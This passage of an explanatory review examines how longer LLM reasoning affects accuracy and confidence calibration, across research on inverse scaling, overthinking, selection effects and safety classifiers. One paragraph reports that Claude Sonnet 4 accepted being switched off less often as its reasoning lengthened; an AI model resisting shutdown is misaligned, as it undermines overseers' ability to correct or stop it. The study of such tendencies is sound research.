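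The loss Bogdan found on questions with no determinable answer fits this pattern. Most of it came from reasoning at all, which lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 66.5%. Reasoning for longer lowered it further, to 62.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the flat curves. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, let p̂ be the trained model, and let R be the answer it gives after any amount of reasoning. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Without outside sources, R depends on A only through what training put into p̂, so

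I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c).

However long the model reasons, its answer cannot contain more information about the fact than the model already had. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

P(error) ≥ 1 − [I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2] / log m.

Suppose a model must give someone's birthday, with 365 equally likely dates, and it learned nothing about that birthday in training. Then I = 0 and the error rate is at least 88%. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The argument applies only to facts the model can't infer from the question or from other things it knows. It doesn't limit a model that has the relevant facts but hasn't yet combined them, which is probably why accuracy on FRAMES rose so much with the first few hundred tokens.

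A further experiment tested these two situations separately. On a set of hard research questions, GPT-5 mini's accuracy with a search tool rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as it reasoned more, and its false answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points. The clerk's question involves both situations. Reasoning may reveal that the email contradicts an earlier invoice, but the model cannot work out whether the supplier changed banks last week if nothing in the documents settles it.

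### Tasks that make longer reasoning fail

Longer reasoning wastes tokens when accuracy stays flat, and it is more dangerous when accuracy falls. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Their results show that inverse scaling can happen, and under what conditions, but not how common it is, because they were looking for failures.

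The experimenters varied reasoning length in two ways. In the forced setup, the prompt gave most models a token budget and told them to use all of it, while OpenAI's models used their built-in effort levels. In the natural setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis without mentioning length. The experimenters then sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy by rank. The forced setup is closer to what a user does by raising the effort setting. In the natural setup, an answer may be long because the model was already having trouble with the question.

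The simplest tasks were counting tasks. A model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given one to five irrelevant statements, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. The irrelevant statements are about probabilities in one version and are snippets of Python code in the other. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning and 85–90% of the time with long reasoning, in both setups. With the code, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the forced setup. With five probability statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural setup.

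OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate on the probability version. On the code version, it started out less accurate than Claude Opus 4 but improved as its effort level rose. The Claude models' accuracy on the probability version still declined when they were told that they didn't need to use the whole budget.

In the reasoning traces, a model would start with the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer partway through, then return to the details and end with a wrong number. The models seemed to assume that the answer had to use everything in the prompt. Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. In one, a room of people had a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there were. Models recognized the birthday paradox and began solving it. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate here, apparently because they made the puzzle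 harder to recognize.

Grade prediction is closer to an ordinary judgment. The models predicted the grades of 500 real students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer in the forced setup, its typical error grew. Its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, several models showed no clear trend, and Qwen3-32B improved. When the models were also given 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades, they could compare real cases and no longer had to rely on what sounded plausible. Every model's errors fell, and only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning.

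In the logic puzzles, models had to work out who lives where, or who has which job, from a list of clues. In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longest answers than in their shortest. In the long traces, they tested one hypothesis after another and kept doubting deductions that were already sound. But in the forced setup, three Claude models and o3-mini generally became more accurate with more reasoning. These opposite trends suggest that long answers in the natural setup were partly a sign of a confused attempt.

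A last set of questions, such as how a model felt about a plan to replace it and switch it off, had no correct answer. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's replies that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 4's longer replies often included doubts about whether the preference they expressed was real. Most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. In a one-shot decision, longer reasoning can change the values a model expresses as well as its beliefs about facts, and an accuracy score would not measure the change in values.

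Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. One of these, GSM-IC, consists of school problems with an irrelevant sentence added, so an irrelevant detail is not enough by itself to lower accuracy. The counting tasks, where accuracy did fall, combined up to five such details with a question so easy that looking for something more complicated could only hurt accuracy.

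### Distractors in newer tests

The nine models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The closest later tests mostly vary the distractors rather than the amount of reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat history or tailor-made misleading passages to eleven sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on questions that require several documents when a misleading passage was added, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics.

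As the distracting text became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the reasoning traces grew longer. Lee and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, but it is weaker evidence that longer thinking lowers accuracy than the forced setup, because a confusing passage can cause both the long trace and the error. They found that longer distractors did not produce longer traces, so the models were reacting to the text's similarity to the question rather than its length.

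*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

| Type of model | Without the passage | With the passage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default (17 models) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 points |
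| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 points |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 points |

The differences in accuracy loss could be due to chance. Reasoning models given the passage were still far more accurate than models with no reasoning mode that weren't given it. Akimitsu compared different models rather than different amounts of reasoning in one model, so some of that advantage may come from the reasoning models being better in other ways. But the result is evidence against the hope that a reasoning model will notice and discard irrelevant information. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the loss caused by the passage.

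*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that distractors lower accuracy most when they overlap with the information the problem requires. In its analogy tasks, the most harmful distractors suggested a competing rule. In tasks where the names in the question identified the relevant facts, similar distractors did little harm. Scrambling the statements also lowered accuracy, although every problem remained solvable.

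### Which of these features real decisions share

Real decisions normally involve irrelevant detail. The clerk might give a model the whole email thread, two years of invoices and the company's payment policy. Few of these documents bear on whether the new bank details are genuine, and many resemble the ones that do. Such a prompt is closer to the tests with similar distractors than to the arithmetic problems with one stray sentence.

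Misleading cues are also common, and in a fraud someone plants them on purpose. A thief who has read the supplier's email can copy the correct invoice number, the familiar signature and the polite reference to last month's order. These cues suggest a genuine supplier, just as sleep and stress seem to predict grades. A long reasoning trace that weighs each cue in turn may give these cues more influence than a short one that starts from the changed bank details.

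Familiar framing carries a different risk, because a model may give the routine answer to a case that looks like a routine change of bank. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems that models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of that gap arises because models often failed the hardest problems anyway, so their accuracy had less room to fall. People are also least likely to check answers to problems that look easy.

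The right answer is rarely obvious at first glance in real decisions, as it was in the counting tasks, so longer reasoning has more errors to correct. The grade predictions are a better guide for such decisions, and there the remedy was a handful of comparable cases with known outcomes. A clerk can often supply some, such as earlier changes of bank details that turned out to be genuine or fraudulent, but someone making the first decision of its kind has no comparable cases to supply.

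## Do falling accuracy curves show that thinking spoils good answers?

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning traces lengthen, and that wrong answers tend to come with longer traces than right ones. The fall could mean that models find the right answer and then abandon it. If long reasoning does cause the errors, someone with one important decision to make should stop the model early. But accuracy can also fall because models finish easy problems first, so the longer traces come mostly from hard ones. In that case no answer has got worse, and stopping early would only lose improvements. Two groups of researchers took opposite sides on this question in 2026.

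### A decline of half a problem

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) argue in *When More Thinking Hurts* that long reasoning spoils answers. They gave two open models, R1-32B and s1-32B, 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. They extended short traces with "Wait", as in the s1 experiment, and cut off long ones at the token budget. R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In one example, the model had the correct count of 220 at 4,000 tokens, then decided that it had overcounted and answered 198.

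These figures can't all be right as described. Each model answered each problem once per budget, so its accuracy must be a multiple of 1/60, or 1.67 percentage points. Thirty-three right answers give 55.0% and 34 give 56.7%, so 55.8% is impossible. None of the 14 AIME accuracies reported across the budgets is a multiple of 1/60. The drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem, and its 95% confidence interval, from 0.4 to 1.4 points, contains no change possible with 60 problems.

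The counts of changed answers have a larger problem. Zhou, Ling and colleagues describe each count as covering all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. Instead, the right-to-wrong count rises from 31 at a starting budget of 1,000 to 83 at 16,000, where it should be zero because no further budget remains. From 12,000 tokens onward, they report 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers when the model had only about 33 to lose. The counts can't be running totals up to each budget either, because the wrong-to-right count falls from 142 to 11. They also can't be changes at a single step, because 142 is more than the number of problems.

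A second test used 198 graduate-level science questions and found a larger drop, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000. But four of its seven reported accuracies are impossible with 198 questions. The mistakes may be in the reporting rather than the experiment, but readers can't tell. The paper therefore provides almost no evidence that accuracy declines at long budgets, or of how often models abandon right answers. At most, its examples illustrate how a model can abandon a right answer.

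### The answer now and the answer later

The opposing paper, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026), defines two probabilities for a user deciding partway through a trace whether to stop the model or let it continue. The commitment is the probability that the answer the model would give now is right. The verdict is the probability that its eventual answer will be right if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy only when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

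Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. In the first, the current answer has a 75% chance of being right, so stopping now gains 25 percentage points. In the second, the current answer has a 25% chance, so stopping now loses 25 points. Knowing only the final answer's chance of being right therefore isn't enough to decide whether to stop. Knowing only the current answer's chance isn't enough either, because a trace whose current answer has a 75% chance might end with a 60% or a 95% chance.

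Watching the verdict for a decline doesn't help either, because an accurate forecast already allows for future mistakes. Suppose the model has the right answer, and continuing will spoil it in 20% of cases. The verdict is already 80%. After the next paragraph of reasoning, it will be higher in some continuations and lower in others but still average 80%. (Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.) A steady verdict is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

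The difference between the two probabilities does measure the harm. Write πₜ for the commitment at step t and Φₜ for the verdict. When the trace ends, the current answer is the final answer, so π becomes 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Seen from step t, the average of that final value is Φₜ. Subtracting the starting value gives

Φₜ − πₜ = expected change in π between step t and the end.

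If the expected change is negative, the model should stop thinking. The expected change is c − d from the earlier formula for the value of thinking, applied to one trace at one moment. Ni and colleagues' network estimates both probabilities.

### Splitting a falling curve

Many accuracy curves average only over the traces still running at each length. Suppose four traces are running and three currently have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of those three finish, one right and one wrong trace remain, and the measured accuracy falls to 50% even though no answer has changed.

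The same reasoning splits any such curve into two parts. Let M(T) be the accuracy at T tokens of the traces still running then, and M(T′) the same for a later length T′. Let N be the accuracy at T of only those traces that go on to reach T′. Adding and subtracting N gives

M(T′) − M(T) = [M(T′) − N] + [N − M(T)].

The first bracket compares the same traces at two lengths, so it measures what the extra reasoning did to their answers. The second compares two groups of traces at the same length, so it measures only the effect of some traces finishing. In the example, M(T) is 75% while N and M(T′) are both 50%, so the first bracket is zero and the second is −25 points.

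Zhou, Rong and Lin measured both parts on MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style math problems. Their two main models have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size), and both were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Every 512 tokens, they copied the reasoning so far, ended it in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original continued undisturbed. The table shows the total changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

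| Model | Accuracy of running traces | Due to changed answers | Due to traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models, the traces that kept running improved, but five of the six accuracy curves fell because the traces that finished were mostly right. The 1.5B model showed the same pattern on harder olympiad problems. When its token limit was raised to 16,384, the estimated improvement beyond 4,096 tokens was 7.9 points, but the confidence interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so a decline in very long traces remains possible.

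The split can also miss spoiled answers. If a trace abandons a right answer and finishes before the next checkpoint, it counts only as a finished trace, and the spoiled answer appears in neither bracket. Measuring these losses requires following traces to their final answers.

Comparisons by natural length have a related flaw, because harder problems produce longer traces. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily with length in 960 traces on AIME problems, and concluded that the extra computation was largely unproductive. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report 71.9% accuracy for traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000. Both results would look much the same even if every additional token helped.

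Comparing traces on the same problem controls for difficulty. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and still found that longer traces were less accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a clear effect only on questions that the model sometimes solved, where accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the model's correct traces. But a long trace may be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the cause, as in Gema and colleagues' natural setup, and *Re²* suggests that the longer traces it sampled had started badly.

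Token limits exaggerate the pattern further. For the 1.5B model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for each additional 512 tokens of natural length. When Zhou, Rong and Lin excluded the traces cut off by the limit, the fall shrank to 2.4 points.

### How often continuing loses a right answer

To measure losses directly, Zhou, Rong and Lin took every trace in which the 1.5B model had a right answer at some checkpoint up to 2,048 tokens, whether or not the trace's final answer was right. This gave 379 starting points, and the model generated four new continuations from each. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer.

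The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points whose original trace had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. In a separate run with eight traces on each of 367 problems, 3.4% of traces reached the right answer early but ended wrong, and ten problems produced 40% of these. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to a single decision, because the risk of losing a right answer by continuing is close to zero on most problems but about half on a few.

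On the earlier $1 million choice, a 3.6-point drop in accuracy costs $36,000 in expectation. But that loss applies only to traces whose current answer is already right. To avoid it, the user would have to stop those traces and let the others continue, and the user doesn't know which ones they are.

Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated how accurate two models would be if perfect knowledge were used to stop each trace at a checkpoint where its answer was right. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model, gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points. The test had only 110 and 80 traces, so each gain comes from two traces, and the confidence intervals extend to 4.5 and 6.2 points. No rule usable in practice both saved tokens and improved accuracy. Stopping when two successive answers agreed, a common method, lowered accuracy to 65.5% and 61.3%, so it would have been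 a poor way to avoid overthinking when stakes are high and tokens are cheap.

Larger models also gain slightly from continuing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight models, from 7 billion parameters up to DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion, on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each place where a trace stated a possible answer. More than 90% of the time, the next stated answer was the same. The text after the first stated answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On the $1 million choice, even a 1.4-point gain is worth $14,000.

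Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much larger losses. They cut each trace at every line break, forced an answer at each cut, and counted a loss if any of these answers was right but the final one was wrong. Qwen3 had losses on 22.1% of graduate-level science questions and InternS1 on 20.3%. On AIME 2025, the rate was 33.3% for both. Stopping each trace at its first right answer would have raised Qwen3's science score from 55.8% to 77.9%. This 22.1-point gain equals the loss rate by definition, so it is not separate evidence.

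The loss rate also includes lucky answers. If a model guesses at random among four options at five different cuts, it picks the right one at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Qwen3's science traces had about 125 lines each, which allows many lucky guesses. Nobody could stop at a lucky answer without already knowing it was right. Zhou, Rong and Lin saw a small effect of this kind. When they checked every 256 tokens instead of every 512, their count of lost answers rose from 5 to 7 in 240 traces.

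Caldarella and colleagues argue against the luck explanation. Among questions that a model answered correctly at some point, it lost the correct answer more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the reverse of what random guessing would produce. This is good evidence that guessing doesn't explain all the losses. But on an open-ended question, a model may try out the right answer as one of several candidates before it has any reason to prefer it.

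One of the most striking results probably comes from selection. In tests on questions about images, only about 20% of traces still had the right answer about 100 lines after first reaching it. Yet in one set of these tests, models finished with the right answer on 66.5% of questions and reached it but then lost it on 10.1%, so about 87% of the traces that ever had the right answer ended with it. The average trace had only 17 lines, so the 20% figure must describe the few traces that were unusually long.

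Caldarella and colleagues agree with Zhou, Rong and Lin about practical stopping rules. When they stopped a trace once its answer had stayed the same for five lines, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and with a two-line threshold it fell to 63.2%.

### Recovering from a wrong turn

A model may also abandon a right answer and then return to it. In Zhou, Rong and Lin's main runs, about 10% of traces switched from right to wrong at some checkpoint, but most switched back before the end.

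To test how strong this recovery is, the experimenters planted a misleading hint at 90 of the points where the 1.5B model had a right answer. The hint, written as if by the model, admitted an earlier error and gave a specific wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32.2% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4% of the time. But when it continued reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint. A user who saw the answer change and stopped the model there would usually have kept a wrong answer.

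Models recover much less well when the bad reasoning is longer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made models continue from a complete line of bad reasoning, which solved the problem wrongly, solved a slightly different problem, or dealt with an unrelated question. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the problems came from mathematics, science and programming. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92% below its normal level. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and solutions to a slightly different problem, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

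Larger models were not safer. After a short irrelevant opening, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. When asked directly, the larger models almost always recognized such a passage as irrelevant, but when it appeared in their own reasoning, they often continued the irrelevant line of thought.

The two experiments' results probably differ because of what the trace already contained. In the hint test, the model had usually worked its way to the right answer before the false sentence appeared, so it could reread or repeat that work. Yang and colleagues' models had only the bad reasoning to build on. Similarly, *Re²* made models continue from the opening parts of traces and found that the more of a bad start a model had to keep, the further its accuracy fell below that of a fresh attempt. If the accounts clerk's model begins by assuming that the supplier's email is authentic,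 a longer trace may do little to correct that assumption.

### What selection leaves unexplained

The selection argument applies to averages over traces still running and to comparisons by natural length, but not to tests that score every problem at every budget, since no problem drops out. Zhou, Ling and colleagues used such a test for their main curve, so the case against that curve rests on its arithmetic. The forced-"Wait" experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* and the forced setup in which Gema and colleagues found inverse scaling are also tests of this kind. When accuracy in these tests falls by more than chance would produce, the extra reasoning, or the method used to extend it, has made answers worse.

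These results are compatible with those of Zhou, Rong and Lin, who let each trace run until the model finished or reached the token limit. A model can improve its answer up to its own stopping point and then make it worse when "Wait" forces it to go on. Raising the effort setting is an intermediate case, because the model still decides when to finish but tends to finish later.

Applying the low loss rate to a large model's judgments is more doubtful. The direct measurements come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly from problems they could solve. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model lost no right answers in 120 traces, but only 12 of those traces had an early right answer to lose, so the result is consistent with a loss rate as high as 25%. Kang and colleagues' evidence from larger models shows a small net gain, but it too comes only from mathematics.

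Mathematics also makes recovery easier, because a model can check its answer by redoing the calculation. Caldarella and colleagues examined correct answers to image questions that models later abandoned. Calculation mistakes were rarely the main cause, and misread images and faulty logic were more common. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase. Such errors are closer than calculation mistakes to those a model might make in a judgment about people or money.

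## Does longer thinking make a model too confident?

Longer thinking can change what a user does even if the model's answer stays the same, because the user may act on the model's confidence. A model's stated confidence is usually more accurate when it reasons than when it answers directly. Asking for even more reasoning often doesn't improve accuracy further, and it can make the model more confident in wrong answers to questions it can't work out.

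### How experimenters measure confidence

The simplest measure is stated confidence, for which the experimenter asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, such as 0.97 for "Unsafe" and 0.03 for "Safe". It isn't available for many closed models. Self-consistency is the share of separate attempts that give the same answer. Experimenters can also combine measures. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts a stated confidence with "0." and averages over the possible next digits, weighting each by its token probability.

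To score these numbers, most experimenters use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin m by its share of the n answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 28 right (70%). Its confidence is 10 points too high in the first bin and 10 points too low in the second, so the ECE is 10 points. The overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is only 78% − 76% = 2 points, because the two errors partly cancel. The ECE is never smaller than the gap.

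A calibrated model's confidence may still fail to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so experimenters also use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### Confidence that rose faster than accuracy

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements from the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The model had to guess the panel's confidence rating for each statement, from "low" to "very high". It was 6% overconfident on average with no reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with 384 tokens of reasoning. On a similar task about how strongly the evidence links various exposures to cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

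Confidence here means the model's estimate of the experts' rating, not its belief that its own answer is right. The result therefore shows that the model overestimated how settled the science was, which could mislead a decision-maker. It doesn't show that the model became more confident in its wrong answers. The reported increases also come from very small reasoning budgets, although the test went up to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with brief reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. It reached 88.3% with web search, but IPCC reports print the rating next to the statement, so the model may have looked up the answer.

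Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models for their confidence in their own answers. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of reasoning on five question sets. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, its average confidence rose between the lowest level and the highest, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. The paper reports this as a rise in expected calibration error (ECE), which equals average confidence when accuracy is zero.

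A model can become more confident on questions it still gets wrong and be perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose it is right 60% of the time with brief reasoning and 70% of the time with long reasoning, and always states those figures as its confidence. Its ECE over all questions is zero in both cases. But on the 30% of questions it gets wrong both times, its confidence has risen by 10 percentage points. Someone who asks one of these questions gets the same wrong answer, stated with more confidence, and has no way of knowing that their question is among the 30%.

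Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning improved calibration on average. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose more than accuracy did. Their best evidence of growing overconfidence is that answers with a stated confidence of 90–95% became more common and less often correct at higher reasoning levels.

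They also had a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the reasoning trace and restate its confidence. This reduced overconfidence for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but increased it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so asking a model to criticize its own reasoning is not a reliable fix.

### Confidence that became more accurate

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets. The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this result. On trivia questions, one reasoning model and its counterpart were right about equally often (72.7% and 71.8%), but their expected calibration errors were 4.2 and 12.9 points.

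The experimenters also interrupted traces at regular intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changed as the traces continued, but calibration steadily improved. To find out why, they rewrote one model's traces to keep only the steps supporting the final answer. Its accuracy on trivia stayed at 73%, but its ECE rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points, slightly worse than the 15.0 it had with no reasoning. The benefit came from considering alternatives and backtracking. Adding "Wait" to force further reasoning did not reliably improve calibration.

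Phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" in a reasoning trace are poor predictors of wrong answers. When Yoon and colleagues removed them, the model became overconfident, but its AUROC on trivia rose from 0.78 to 0.84. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to think made them express uncertainty more often, but these expressions often did not predict whether the answer was right.

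*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen et al., 2025) tested models on problems with several solutions, such as finding every class timetable without a conflict. It compared the model's confidence with the share of valid solutions it had found. With short reasoning, the ECE was above 78 points in all three model families. Long reasoning lowered it by at least 18 points, but it stayed above 56 for the open models. In two families, the long and short versions were different models, so training may explain part of the difference. But when Guan and colleagues paused long traces at successive points, they saw that the model found more solutions and became less confident that its list was complete as it reasoned for longer. The comparable question for the accounts clerk is whether the model has thought of every way the request could be fraudulent.

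Guan and colleagues also found lower confidence after longer traces, as did Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) in *Thinking Out Loud*. As with accuracy, this may only be because harder questions produce longer traces. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length separated right from wrong answers on a set of math problems about as well in models without reasoning training (AUROC 0.878) as in models with it (0.872).

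*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) varied the effort setting directly on more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models estimated 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and gave a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. Higher effort widened the ranges but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. The choice of model mattered far more than the effort setting, with ranges from Claude Opus 4.5 containing the true value 42.6% of the time and those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%.

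Hobor and colleagues brought most of the ranges close to 95% coverage by widening them based on the model's errors on other questions with known answers. Someone making a single decision would need a record of similar cases to do the same.

### Does a first guess lock the model in?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that long reasoning inherently inflates confidence. On their account, a model starts from a first guess, and each new token tends to agree with the text before it. As the trace grows, the guess appears to have more support and the model becomes more confident. Accuracy does not improve, because whether the answer is right depends only on the first guess.

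The proof assumes that the first guess never changes, but the paper's own experiment contradicts this. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions with four amounts of reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most, which could hardly happen if its first guesses never changed. Its average confidence rose less, from about 95% to 98%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy halved from 49.3 to 24.5 points.

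Hiremath and Hiremath base their case on expected calibration error (ECE), which they report as 4.4 points with no reasoning and 10.4 with brief reasoning. Both figures are impossible, because ECE cannot be smaller than the overconfidence gap, which was 49.3 points with no reasoning and 24.9 with brief reasoning. They could score only 574 of 1,368 responses, and they acknowledge that confident responses may have been easier to score.

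A model's first guess often survives further reasoning. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' direct answers with their answers after full reasoning, and found that when the direct answer was wrong, full reasoning often led to the same answer. In the mathematics traces that Kang and colleagues examined, usually less than 2% of the re-examinations after a first stated answer corrected a wrong answer. But Zhou, Rong and Lin found large gains from continued reasoning in unfinished traces, so the assumption that first guesses survive holds for only some traces.

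A model's confidence can fall during reasoning even when its answer stays the same. In one of Yoon and colleagues' traces, the model's answer was the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes throughout. Its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

The lock-in argument fits token probabilities better. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that read images as well as text, and found that the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate during reasoning whether the answer was right or wrong. If a model has just concluded in its reasoning that the bank details are genuine, it will almost certainly write "genuine" next, however bad the argument was. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) also studied models that read images and text, and found that after thinking, their token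 probabilities no longer gave a useful warning of errors.

### When false alarms must be rare

Inflated token probabilities are most harmful when a user acts only on the most certain cases. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect unsafe text or false statements. They set the threshold so that a model flagged at most 1% of harmless items, then measured the share of bad items it caught. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to detect unsafe text, thinking raised ordinary accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But at the strict threshold, it cut the share of unsafe texts caught from 40.0% to 13.8%.

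Thinking pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including many that were wrong. In one case, the model first gave a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned about get-rich-quick schemes. Detection fell because harmless texts like this one received some of the highest scores. Extreme scores alone would not have reduced it, since detection with a threshold depends only on how the scores rank the texts.

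To see what this could cost, suppose that payments behave like these texts, with genuine bank details as the thing to detect. Let 80% of requests be genuine, and let a wrong payment lose 99 times what a right one gains. If the clerk pays only when the score passes the strict threshold, each request is worth

0.8 × 0.400 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 99 = 0.122

without thinking, and

0.8 × 0.138 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 99 = −0.088

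with it. The more accurate model would lose money at this threshold.

Thinking often made models worse at catching false answers, but not always. On questions about Covid-19 research, it raised the share of false answers that QwQ-32B caught from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model already made few false alarms there. Averaging the scores with and without thinking worked better than using either alone. Over six sets of questions, QwQ-32B caught 51.8% of false answers without thinking, 39.2% with it and 58.0% with the average.

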